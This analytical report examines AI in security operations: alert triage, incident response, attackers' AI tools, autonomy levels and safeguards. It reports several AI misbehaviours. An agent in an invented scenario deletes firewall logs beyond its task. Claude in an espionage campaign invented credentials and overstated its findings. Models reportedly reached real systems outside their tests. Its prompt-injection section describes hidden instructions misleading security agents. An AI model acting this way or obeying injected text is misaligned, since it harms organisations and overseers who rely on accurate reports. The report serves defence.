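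The researchers then built a better system from several agents. One gathers evidence and reaches a verdict, another looks for flaws in that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision. The system can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has completed a sufficiently thorough search. It missed only seven of the 225 attack alerts (3%) and passed 18% of all alerts to people. It cost about 11 cents per alert, so a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $1,100 a day.

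The debate between agents probably contributed less than the design suggests. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the evidence-gathering agent alone caught 50, as many as the full system, with less than a fifth of the computation. The extra agents reduced false alarms from five to one, but most of the improvement in catching attacks seems to come from how the first agent searches for evidence and treats empty results.

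The test was also easier than it looks. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, while the new system caught 218 with 12 false alarms. The agents could not have known this in advance, but it means the test mostly measured whether they could recognise noisy scanning of a website. Only two alerts came from the later stage in which the attacker gained more control over a machine, and the new system missed one.

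A second recording had a wider range of attacks, including data theft, and the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. That is encouraging, but 20 alerts are too few to give a reliable rate.

Attacks make up a much smaller share of alerts in real SOCs than the 18% in the main test. If ten alerts in 10,000 were real attacks and the system performed as it did in the test, it would pass on about 127 alerts, including nearly all ten attacks. Most of the alerts analysts received would still be harmless, but they would have almost 99% fewer to read.

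### Investigating and repairing the damage

Once a SOC has confirmed an attack, it has to reconstruct what happened, which is harder than sorting alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana et al., 2026), a study by Concordia University and Canada's military research agency, tested 11 models with questions about 25 incidents from platforms that train junior analysts. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 82% of the questions correctly on average but got every answer right in only eight incidents.

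Small errors add up quickly. Each incident had about nine questions, and a model with an 82% chance of answering each one correctly would get all nine right about one time in six. The questions also depended on each other, so a model that failed to extract a malicious file could not answer questions about what the file did. These models are now more than a year old. They had improved quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 58%, and its successor GPT-5 reached 81%.

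The questions also gave the models some guidance on what to look for, and the task gets much harder without it. *CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a test by Chinese and Hong Kong researchers, gave agents an average of 531,000 characters of security records per case and no clues about the attack. Even advanced systems of several agents struggled to reconstruct what had happened. *A Survey on Agentic Security* reports that leading models also "fail badly" at finding attacks in raw Windows records without hints.

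The most realistic test of response, *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), starts with computers that an attacker has already taken over. Researchers from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology carried out real attacks on ten cloud computers and saved copies of the disks. They gave 23 AI models these copies and the alerts, and asked for an account of the intrusion and a repair plan. Three other AI models graded the answers against 280 points that security experts had written.

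Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 72.4%, but no model found and planned repairs for everything on even one computer. All the models were better at detection than at planning repairs. They usually suggested the obvious first fix but left the job incomplete.

The models also had trouble detecting the ways attackers keep their access, such as a scheduled task that reinstalls the malicious program every night. On average, they scored 75% on detecting the intrusion and 59% on detecting these methods. This gap is serious because if a team removes the malicious program but misses the scheduled task, the attacker will be back the next day.

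AI can speed up some repairs once someone knows what to do. The security company Batuta has a tool that turns an instruction such as "block port 445" into a script for the right type of computer. Batuta claims in a case study that tasks which took an hour now take under a minute, which would be at least 60 times faster, but the same study lists a speed-up of at most 12 times for writing scripts. Another company, Dream, uses AI to take malicious programs apart and draft instructions for removing them. It reports that this work takes up to 95% less time, with people reviewing the results before anyone acts on them.

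Faster tools help less when organisational problems cause the delay. For *Relentless Defense* (2026), the network and security company Cisco asked 8,000 security practitioners what would have made the biggest difference in their last incident. Six in ten named an organisational problem, such as disconnected teams or scattered data. In the group Cisco rated highest, 78% said AI had made their response and repairs more than 50% faster, compared with 47% of everyone else. For detection, the shares were 79% and 47%. But speed counted towards the rating, so the top group was likely to report faster work whatever AI contributed.

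Recovery, the final stage, has the least evidence. The World Economic Forum found little practical use of AI at this stage and mostly lists possibilities, such as keeping recovery plans up to date and simulating large failures to test them. Progress may be slow because mistakes in recovery are so serious. A company that restores its systems from a backup containing an attacker's hidden foothold has to start again, and such footholds are among the things the models in Alibaba's test most often missed.

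## How attackers use AI and which side gains

The World Economic Forum wrote in its press release for the white paper that attackers increasingly use AI to "automate deception, generate malware and scale attacks at machine speed". By December 2026 there was good evidence that AI had made attacks faster and cheaper, but little evidence that it had given criminals new kinds of attack. British security officials expected attackers to gain more than defenders for the time being, because defenders could not yet use AI as freely.

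### What AI changes in an attack

Clumsy writing used to be a common sign of phishing. Language models write fluently in many languages and can adapt each message to its reader, so clumsy writing is no longer much use as a sign. Other AI tools imitate a person's voice or face, which lets a criminal pose as a manager on a call. In IBM's 2025 breach study, attackers used AI in 16% of breaches, and 37% of those, or about 6% of all the breaches studied, involved AI-written phishing. The true share could be higher, because nobody can tell from a well-written email whether a person wrote it.

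AI also speeds up research on targets. A criminal who wants to impersonate a supplier has to find out who the supplier is and who approves its invoices. These details are often public but scattered, and a model can collect them for thousands of companies at once. Criminals can therefore research small companies as closely as they used to research only large ones.

There is less evidence on malware. In late 2025 Google's researchers concluded that existing tools were not very successful and were still being tested, according to a news roundup by ICAEW, an accountants' institute in England and Wales. Models have improved so much since then that this conclusion is a poor guide to the end of 2026.

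AI has so far made the biggest difference to attacks on known weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on security, announced on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers' tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly, adapted immediately after failures and cost little to run, but they gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked before.

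In an earlier assessment of threats up to 2027, the NCSC expected AI-assisted research into vulnerabilities and exploits to be the most important development. AI has found tens of thousands of possible flaws, but mostly for defenders. The attackers the agency described in November were still getting in through forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs.

Lower costs can make many more companies profitable to attack, even if the methods are old. Suppose a criminal needs a day to probe a small company, values that day at $300, and earns $10,000 from one attempt in 100. The average attempt brings in $100, so it isn't worth the criminal's time. If an AI agent makes the same attempt for $5 and succeeds half as often, the average attempt brings in $50, and attacking small companies becomes profitable.

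Thoroughness has a similar effect. If an organisation has 1,000 points an attacker could try, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being open, a person who tries 50 has about a 5% chance of finding a way in. An AI agent that tries all 1,000 has a 63% chance, although it is no better at opening any one of them.

The World Economic Forum goes further in its white paper. Citing a report by Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, it claims that work which "once required weeks of effort can now be executed in minutes", but it does not specify which work. "Minutes" agrees with the NCSC's account of finding a forgotten key, but there is much weaker evidence that attackers can complete a whole attack that quickly, from choosing a victim to stealing the data.

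### Campaigns that agents largely run

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, in an espionage operation against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign.

That percentage is hard to interpret. If an agent sends thousands of routine requests and a person makes five decisions, the agent has taken nearly all the actions, but the campaign may still depend on those five decisions. ICAEW noted that Claude also invented usernames and passwords and claimed to have extracted secrets that were already public. The attackers could not simply trust its results, which limited how much they could let it do unsupervised.

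A year later, attackers no longer had to build such a system. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report weaknesses, use programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and let the model use them step by step. Criminals now use these programs too. The best known is ARTEX, which was released as free, open-source software in July 2026. The FBI says it has been used maliciously since at least August.

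ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but by then people had copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers, but the count shows that taking down the original did little to stop the tool from spreading.

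On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against organisations worldwide, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the "SI" in the announcement's term "SI-enabled" stands for "super intelligence", which a Trump administration order requires agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The term therefore doesn't mean that the attackers have unusually powerful models.

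In the attacks the FBI warned about, AI tools automate the steps from studying a network to stealing its data, but people still choose the targets and supervise. The FBI's phrase in the title of Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026) describes this more accurately than the headline of The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), which makes the attacks sound independent of people.

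The models can do more than these attacks required. On 1 December the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved Zero Energy, a practice network that was the hardest test Britain's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that nobody had planted a flaw in the network for the models to find. In DARPA's contest a year earlier, the organisers did plant flaws for the systems to find. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that the risk has changed for all organisations.

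The Zero Energy result measures ability but doesn't show how often criminals use it. Breaking into a system also doesn't always require a very capable model's full ability. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their tests. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

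### Counting attacks and proving that AI caused them

The number of recorded attacks can rise because of AI, but also because criminals find a new way to make money, a supplier fails or more victims report attacks. Even when attackers used AI, they might have succeeded without it. Japan's figures from autumn 2026, the most dramatic published so far, illustrate how hard it is to isolate AI's effect.

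Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate rose fivefold, from about 10 reports to about 52. From April to mid-October the regulator received 2,094 reports, compared with 1,256 in the entire previous fiscal year. These totals exclude financial and telecoms companies.

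One attack on a shared supplier can produce many reports, however, because each affected company has to file its own. On 13 November attackers hit KARTE, an information distribution service run by Plaid, and about 2,200 companies suffered data breaches as a result, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a story by the news agency Jiji Press. If all of them filed reports, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October.

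Private counts show a smaller rise. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026), a Turkish news story, gives 193 reported incidents in Japan in October, 138% more than in September, which implies about 81 that month. MM Research Institute counted 237 breaches in November, including 52 at providers of cloud services for businesses, which had fewer than ten a month until the summer. Attacks in Japan almost certainly increased, but probably by much less than the regulator's figures suggest.

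The evidence for a link to AI is weaker still. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) says many of the breaches "are thought to be engineered" with the help of AI tools, but it gives no number and does not describe how anyone established this. The surge did come soon after the new attack tools appeared, but it could also have come from a wave of attacks on a few popular suppliers by people using ordinary methods.

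British figures from before the surge show that incident counts can change for reasons other than AI. Quinn's *UK Facing 4 Major Cyber-Attacks Each Week, Warns NCSC* reports that the NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The agency blamed growing dependence on digital systems and a sharp increase in ransomware, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). The rate then stayed at about four a week while AI was improving quickly. In The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, describes the rate as roughly steady since October 2025, although most of the incidents now came from hostile governments.

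The "marked rise" that the NCSC announced in November is better evidence about AI than the Japanese totals, because it refers to attacks in which the agency saw AI being used. Attack programs like ARTEX leave recognisable traces, and the FBI has published some of them along with 102 internet addresses. Skinner reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. None of the three agencies gave a count of incidents, and the FBI named no victims or culprits.

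An increase in attacks that use AI does not necessarily mean more attacks overall, since criminals may just be changing tools. Three weeks before the NCSC announced the rise, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both observations can be true, because attackers may have been using AI to exploit old weaknesses while leaving most of the new ones alone.

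### The case for defenders and the case for attackers

The World Economic Forum argues in the white paper that AI can help defenders regain the advantage because they know their own systems. An attacker's AI may find a weak server, but the owner knows whether it holds customer records and can decide what to fix first. The Forum takes this argument from a 2024 paper by Google, which sells security products.

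The argument depends on whether the defender's AI can use what the defender knows. The agent in the university study, for example, kept treating a harmless service as suspicious because no system recorded what the analysts knew about it. The Forum warns that missing or inconsistent data can lead to wrong conclusions and missed threats. Many organisations don't have a complete list of their computers, and an attacker's agent that maps such a network could produce a more complete map of parts of it than the owner has.

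Defenders can also use a good AI model to find and remove flaws before they release software, so that no attacker can ever use them. Horne says AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever", and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month. If software contains a limited number of serious flaws, defenders could eventually find most of them. That will take longer if developers also use AI to write new code faster than they can check it.

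This helps much less with software already in use, especially on old equipment that the owner cannot easily patch. Every published patch also reveals to attackers where the flaw was, so releasing many patches can make the organisations that don't install them less safe.

A third advantage is early access to the best models. Project Glasswing let selected defenders start fixing flaws before criminals had comparable models. But attackers often don't need the best model. The NCSC found them using cheap open models or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers, and both kinds were good enough to find old weaknesses.

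Attackers have an advantage in getting in, because they need only one entry point while defenders have to protect all of them. Once inside, an intruder usually still has to find valuable data, gain access to it and remove it, and a single alarm during any of these steps is enough to alert the defender. Current AI attack tools are bad at this stage because their activity is easy to detect, but that helps only organisations with people or software monitoring for it. The NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier.

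Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will favour attackers, at least in the short term. Chismon starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack is a technical problem and defence a political one. A criminal can use an AI agent to attack a network without asking anyone, but a security team that wants an agent to change a company's systems has to persuade the people who depend on them. Chismon also considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on.

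The two sides are closer than they seem. Joshi, for the Forum, claims only that AI could tip the balance towards defenders. In *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, the Northern Ireland Cyber Security Centre also sees "strong potential" for better defences in the future, but thinks that AI makes attacks easier and faster in the near term. They disagree mainly about how long the near term will last, which depends largely on how quickly organisations can install fixes.

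### Why faster patches can leave a longer gap

The *exposure window* starts when a working exploit for a vulnerability appears and ends when the organisation installs the patch. AI can lengthen it by speeding up exploit development or shorten it by speeding up patching.

Suppose someone discovers a flaw on day 0. Without AI, the developer needs 10 days to write a patch, the organisation needs another 20 to install it, and an exploit appears on day 20, so the organisation is exposed from day 20 to day 30. Now suppose AI cuts the time needed to write the patch to one day and brings the exploit forward to day 2, while installation still takes 20 days. The organisation is then exposed from day 2 to day 21, which is 19 days instead of 10.

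| Who uses AI | Patch ready | Patch installed | Exploit appears | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 20 | 10 |
| Only defenders | Day 1 | Day 21 | Day 20 | 1 |
| Only attackers | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 2 | 28 |
| Both | Day 1 | Day 21 | Day 2 | 19 |

When both sides use AI, exposure almost doubles, from 10 days to 19, because the attacker saves 18 days while the patch is ready only nine days sooner. Defensive AI is still worth having, because without it the organisation would be exposed for 28 days. But writing patches even faster can save at most one more day. To get back to 10 days of exposure, the organisation would have to install the patch in 11 days instead of 20, and to avoid exposure it would have to install it in one.

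Measurements also suggest that attackers move faster than defenders, though the best-known ones predate the latest AI models. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that attackers took an average of 63 days after a patch's release to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, and had fully fixed only about 54% of them by the end of the year.

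Subtracting five days from 32 gives an exposure window of about four weeks. This estimate is rough because the two studies looked at different flaws, and one figure is an average while the other is a median. Mandiant's figure also covers only exploited flaws, and attackers never exploit most flaws. Still, attackers were already exploiting flaws well before defenders installed patches when programs like ARTEX did not yet exist, and recent AI cannot have caused most of the fall from 63 days.

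AI may also slow installation by increasing the number of patches. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for such a surge, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. A team that can test and install 10 patches a week, but starts receiving 30, falls behind by 20 every week. It would have to choose which patches to install first, and a wrong choice could leave a dangerous flaw open for months.

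In its December advice, the NCSC asked organisations to install urgent patches within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet. Connecting fewer systems is often easier, and it gives the owner time, because outsiders can't directly exploit flaws in a system they can't reach, even if no patch exists. According to the NCSC post that Martin reports, good practice can also prevent nearly all the AI attacks the agency has seen.

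### Who can use the best defences

Large companies are better placed to shorten the gap. They adopt AI for security more often than small companies and charities do, and they can employ people to act on its findings. A small firm may have one person who looks after the computers alongside other work, and a tool that finds 200 weaknesses may burden that person more than it helps.

The World Economic Forum says small and medium-sized firms may be able to introduce AI with less trouble because their systems are simpler and they can make decisions faster. It advises them to start with one or two important uses, run a cheap trial and use the AI already included in products they own. The advice is reasonable, but none of the white paper's 20 case studies compares a small firm that followed it with one that didn't.

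Small firms can also leave much of the patching to a cloud provider, which installs patches for all its customers at once. For software that the provider runs, the time these firms stay vulnerable may shrink from weeks to hours. But in the attack on KARTE, one provider's failure led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, most of which could probably have done nothing to prevent it. Providers are also attractive targets, since one successful attack can yield the data of many firms.

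The gap between the best AI models and those that anyone can download gives defenders some time. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. That is plenty of time for an organisation that installs patches in 20 days, but it doesn't help a hospital whose scanner will never receive a patch.

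The lag also protects defenders less than you would expect from its length, because resellers give criminals illegal access to closed models, and attackers don't need the latest models to exploit old weaknesses. Small organisations and volunteer developers can also use open models to check their own systems without paying a leading AI company, so a shorter lag would help some defenders as well as attackers.

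### Two meanings of "competitive advantage"

The Daily Squib and the Forum both promise a "competitive advantage" in the headlines of their article and press release. In business, the phrase normally means an edge over rival firms, but in an article about cybersecurity it could also mean an edge over attackers. Neither text makes clear which meaning applies, and the two claims need quite different evidence.

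The white paper argues that defenders can combine AI with private knowledge of their own systems, "thereby regaining strategic advantage" over attackers. Evidence for this would have to show that, when attackers also use AI, attacks succeed less often against organisations with defensive AI than against similar ones without it. The case studies mostly measure how much faster staff complete a task. A team can investigate alerts 37% faster and still fall further behind attackers if attacks become twice as fast.

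The phrase "competitive advantage" appears in the white paper only in a table about whether to build AI tools or buy them. In it, the Forum predicts that tools a company builds for itself will provide "proprietary competitive advantage" and calls bought products a "commodity utility". Although most organisations may be better protected, by that reasoning they should not expect an advantage over their rivals, because they will buy the same products.

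The Forum does not measure this kind of advantage either. To do so, it would need to compare similar firms and check whether those with better AI defences won more customers, lost fewer days to attacks or paid less for insurance. IBM's $1.9 million figure comes closest, since it compares the costs of different companies. But those companies were not necessarily rivals, and AI may not be the cause of the difference.

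A firm can also gain on its rivals without reducing the total number of victims, if its better defences lead a criminal to attack another company instead. The firm would then have a reason to keep its methods to itself. In September 2026, technology firms jointly called for collective defence, in which companies share what they know. A defender who shares the traces of an attack gives up a small lead over competitors, but everyone who receives them can block the same attacker.

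## How much a security system should do without a person

A security system that acts by itself can stop an attacker at three in the morning, but it can also cut off customers, employees or patients because of a false alarm. The World Economic Forum advises organisations to give AI more freedom when an action carries little risk and is easy to undo. This is a good starting point, but an action that is easy to undo can still do lasting harm, and the best choice also depends on how soon a person would otherwise respond.

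### Four levels of autonomy

In the white paper, the World Economic Forum divides security AI into four levels.

| What the AI does | Example | Label in the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Assists | Summarises security alerts | Full human oversight |
| Recommends | Flags a malicious file and waits for an analyst to click "quarantine", which locks the file away | Human-in-the-loop |
| Executes, but people can override it | Blocks a suspicious internet address, which administrators can unblock if it belongs to a trusted partner | Human-in-the-loop |
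| Executes independently | Coordinates the defence against a flood of hostile traffic, while a supervising AI agent checks its actions against security policy | Human-out-of-the-loop |

The most important difference between the levels is whether the AI needs a person's approval before it acts, and the labels make this easy to miss. An AI that recommends a quarantine does nothing until an analyst agrees, while one that blocks an address acts before anyone reviews the decision. The Forum calls both "human-in-the-loop", so a company that asks a supplier for a human in the loop could get either.

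The term "human-in-the-loop" causes the same trouble in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025). The paper uses it for a level where agents work alone and involve analysts only in exceptional cases, although AI that acts only with human approval is one level below. The paper also has a clearer term, "human-on-the-loop", for people who supervise without approving each step. A buyer would do better to ignore the labels and ask what the system can do without a person's approval.

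One product can also work at several levels of autonomy. Standard Chartered says its AI assistant for analysts operates under a "strict human-in-the-loop model", but the same platform closes repetitive low-risk cases by itself. The bank can turn the automation off with a kill switch.

An override helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. An administrator can review ten blocked addresses a day, but not ten thousand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. When that happens, the system is effectively acting independently, even if people are able to override it.

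### When acting at once is worth the risk

The Forum's rule is that the AI's autonomy should depend on how risky and reversible an action is. People should keep control of high-stakes actions with lasting consequences, even if that slows the response.

Reversibility is harder to judge than it sounds, because the organisation must be able to reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself. An administrator can unblock a partner's address in seconds, but that will not bring back the orders that failed to arrive while it was blocked.

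A simple calculation makes the rule more precise. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *B* the damage avoided by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the damage caused by acting on a false alarm. Acting automatically is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as requiring *p* to be greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose a security system can isolate a laptop by disconnecting it from the network. Suppose also that isolating an innocent employee's laptop costs $500 in lost work and help-desk time, and that 9% of alerts are real attacks, as with the better of the two invented detectors in the discussion of false alarms. At night, the analyst on call needs an hour to respond, and isolating the laptop at once avoids an average of $20,000 in damage per real attack. During the day, an analyst looks at the alert within five minutes,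 so isolating the laptop at once avoids only $2,000.

| | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage avoided per alert | 0.09 × $20,000 = $1,800 | 0.09 × $2,000 = $180 |
| Expected damage caused per alert | 0.91 × $500 = $455 | 0.91 × $500 = $455 |
| Probability of a real attack needed | 2.4% | 20% |
| Better choice | Isolate at once | Wait for the analyst |

The system should therefore have different levels of autonomy at different hours for the same alert about the same laptop, even though ten out of eleven isolations at night would be mistakes. The Forum's rule does not cover this, because the action's risk and reversibility change little.

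The difference between an hour and five minutes is realistic. *What are the hidden costs of a fragmented cybersecurity strategy?* (Alharbi, 2026) cites a report by the security vendor CrowdStrike in which attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to the systems they were after. An analyst who arrives after an hour will often be too late.

An AI should meet a far stricter requirement before closing an alert as a duplicate than before isolating a laptop, even though closing an alert looks like the safest action. Unlike isolating a laptop, closing an alert does harm when the alert is real, and leaving it open takes only a minute or so of an analyst's time. If closing an alert automatically saves $5 of work and closing a real attack costs $50,000, the AI should close the alert only if the chance of an attack is below about one in 10,000.

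A good system may meet this limit. Tsegai and colleagues built one that missed 3% of attack alerts. In a SOC with ten attack alerts among 10,000, that would leave about one attack in every 32,000 closed alerts. But if a missed attack cost $500,000, the limit would be one in 100,000, and the same system would not meet it. Merging duplicates is much safer than dismissing them, because the original alert stays open and an analyst can still see everything attached to it.

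Mistakenly shutting down a hospital server that holds medication orders could delay treatment, and restarting it an hour later would not undo any harm to patients. Waiting for a person to decide is dangerous too, since ransomware could put the same server out of action for weeks.

The formula doesn't help much here because nobody can estimate the costs well. Suppose a prompt shutdown would avoid $3 million in damage. If a mistaken shutdown costs $500,000, the hospital should act when the chance of a real attack is above 14%. If it costs $10 million, the chance has to be above 77%. Because the range is so wide, a person who knows which patients depend on the server should decide. Meanwhile, the AI could take a smaller step, such as disconnecting the server from the internet but keeping it available on the wards, provided the hospital has already checked that nothing essential uses that connection.

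All of this assumes that the system can correctly identify each machine. Alharbi points out that a payment gateway and a printer do not carry the same risk. If the hospital's inventory lists the medication server as an ordinary office computer, the AI will apply the wrong rule.

National cyber agencies are more cautious than the Forum. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its guidance with two American agencies and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The US agency CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May, three days before the Forum's white paper came out. Like the Forum, the agencies recommend classifying actions by impact and reversibility, and they add likelihood. But they also advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, whereas the Forum looks forward to agents that work like an "autonomous cyber immune system".

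A good argument for the agencies' caution is that an attacker can change the 9%, which the calculation for the laptop treats as fixed. Someone who learns that a company isolates laptops automatically could deliberately trigger false alarms so that the company disconnects its own staff. A limit on how many machines the system may isolate in an hour would contain the damage, and a person could approve any beyond that.

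### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A SOC's agent has to read material that attackers wrote, such as emails, web requests and harmful files. A language model receives this material and its own instructions as one stream of text, so an attacker can include text that the model treats as an instruction. Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*.

David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because a model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C advises limiting what a model can do if an attack succeeds. A model reading text from an outsider should have no more access than that outsider would.

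Applied strictly, this rule would stop a security agent from doing almost anything, since nearly all its evidence contains text from outsiders. A workable compromise is to have the evidence read by an agent that can only choose an answer from a short list, and to let ordinary software with fixed rules decide what happens next. An attacker might still get the agent to choose a wrong answer but could not make it delete files.

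Wrong answers remain a problem. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested an AI that analyses security records. Hidden instructions misled it in 26.6% of cases on average without safeguards and in 11.8% with the strongest safeguard, which restricted its answers to fixed forms. The test used artificial records and one small, old model, GPT-4o mini, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

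Stronger models generally resist attacks better, though not perfectly. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents and succeeded at least once against each of 13 leading models. Security varied sharply between models, and the more capable ones were not always more secure, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

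Newer results are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes its later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of this kind. But an attacker who sends traffic to a company's website can usually try far more than 15 times. An organisation should therefore still limit the agent's access and watch for failed attempts, which may reveal an attacker who is experimenting.

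### Errors that pass between agents

Agents that work together can also mislead each other without any attacker. If one agent wrongly reports that a laptop belongs to a contractor, a second may treat the contractor's unusual working hours as normal, and a third may close the alert. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) finds that groups of agents filter out isolated mistakes fairly well, but that errors can grow into a false consensus when agents keep reusing each other's text. It proposes a software layer that tracks where each claim came from and controls how it spreads.

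In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) predicted which systems would be most vulnerable to spreading errors by measuring how individual agents respond to mistakes in the messages they receive. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results (1 is a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. They also used the predictions to target corrections. The tests covered knowledge and reasoning tasks, so a SOC would have to repeat the measurements on its own agents.

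These findings matter for the Forum's independent level, at which a supervising agent may be the only check before an action takes effect. A supervisor that reads only the first agent's account will probably repeat its errors. Adding a review made results worse in one of the designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested. A supervisor is more useful if it has to look up the evidence itself, for example by checking company records to see who owns the laptop. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

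### Access rights and responsibility

In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company lets an agent install patches on all its devices and gives it permission to change almost any file. Someone outside the IT team asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting evidence that investigators might need.

The standard safeguard is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The agencies also recommend passwords and keys that expire when a job is finished, and logs that agents cannot alter. Batuta's tool, which turns plain-language instructions into scripts, has checks against wiping disks or disabling security software and requires a user's approval for sensitive operations.

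Neither Batuta nor the agencies published measurements of how often such limits prevent harm. The case for them is mainly logical. If ordinary software enforces the limit, rather than the model itself, an agent without permission to delete logs can't delete them even if someone deceives it.

It can be unclear who is responsible when several agents contribute to one action. If three agents disconnect a surgeon's computer, one planning, one searching and one carrying out commands, the records may be scattered across three systems. The agencies advise giving each agent its own identity, keeping one combined log of the agents' exchanges and assigning responsibility for errors in advance. They admit that the logs can be so large and repetitive that people struggle to find anything useful in them.

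Singapore's government takes a similar approach in a framework that its digital ministry announced in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). One of the framework's four parts is to make humans "meaningfully accountable", according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). For a SOC, that could mean naming one manager who decides which machines the AI may isolate and who answers for the mistakes. To be meaningfully accountable, that manager would need the power to change the settings.

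### Lost skills and outages

The Forum warns that analysts who rarely investigate by hand may lose the ability to do so, even as they need it to correct the AI. People may also stop checking a system that is usually right. Fintech News Singapore reports that the Singaporean regulator lists this "automation bias" among the risks of agents.

There is good evidence that analysts trust AI too much. In Bono's trial, analysts with AI were much more likely than those without it to miss a malicious email that the AI had wrongly marked harmless. But the trial was too short to show whether analysts' skills fade over months or years of using AI. A SOC could find out by having its analysts work one shift a month without AI and tracking how many planted attacks they miss. Simulating AI failures, as the Forum advises, would serve the same purpose.

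These drills would also prepare the team for an outage. A SOC might receive 10,000 alerts a day, of which the AI passes on about 130. At 15 minutes each, those take about 32 hours, a day's work for four analysts. If the AI failed for an hour, about 417 unsorted alerts would arrive, and checking them by hand would take more than 100 hours. The team needs a simpler fallback, such as fixed rules that put alerts about the most important machines first.

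The agencies recommend that agents stop and hand over to people when uncertain, that a backup take over after a failure, and that parts of the system keep working when others break. Designers still have to decide what it means for a system to fail safely. If the AI that screens a hospital's network traffic fails, letting all traffic through exposes the hospital to attack, but blocking it all could interrupt care. Neither the Forum nor the agencies give figures on how well such fallbacks work during real outages, so an organisation's best evidence will probably come from a drill.

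### Four steps and a sound pilot

The Forum recommends adopting AI in four steps:

1. **Align.** Managers decide which business goal the AI should serve, explain what it can't do and get senior executives to support it.
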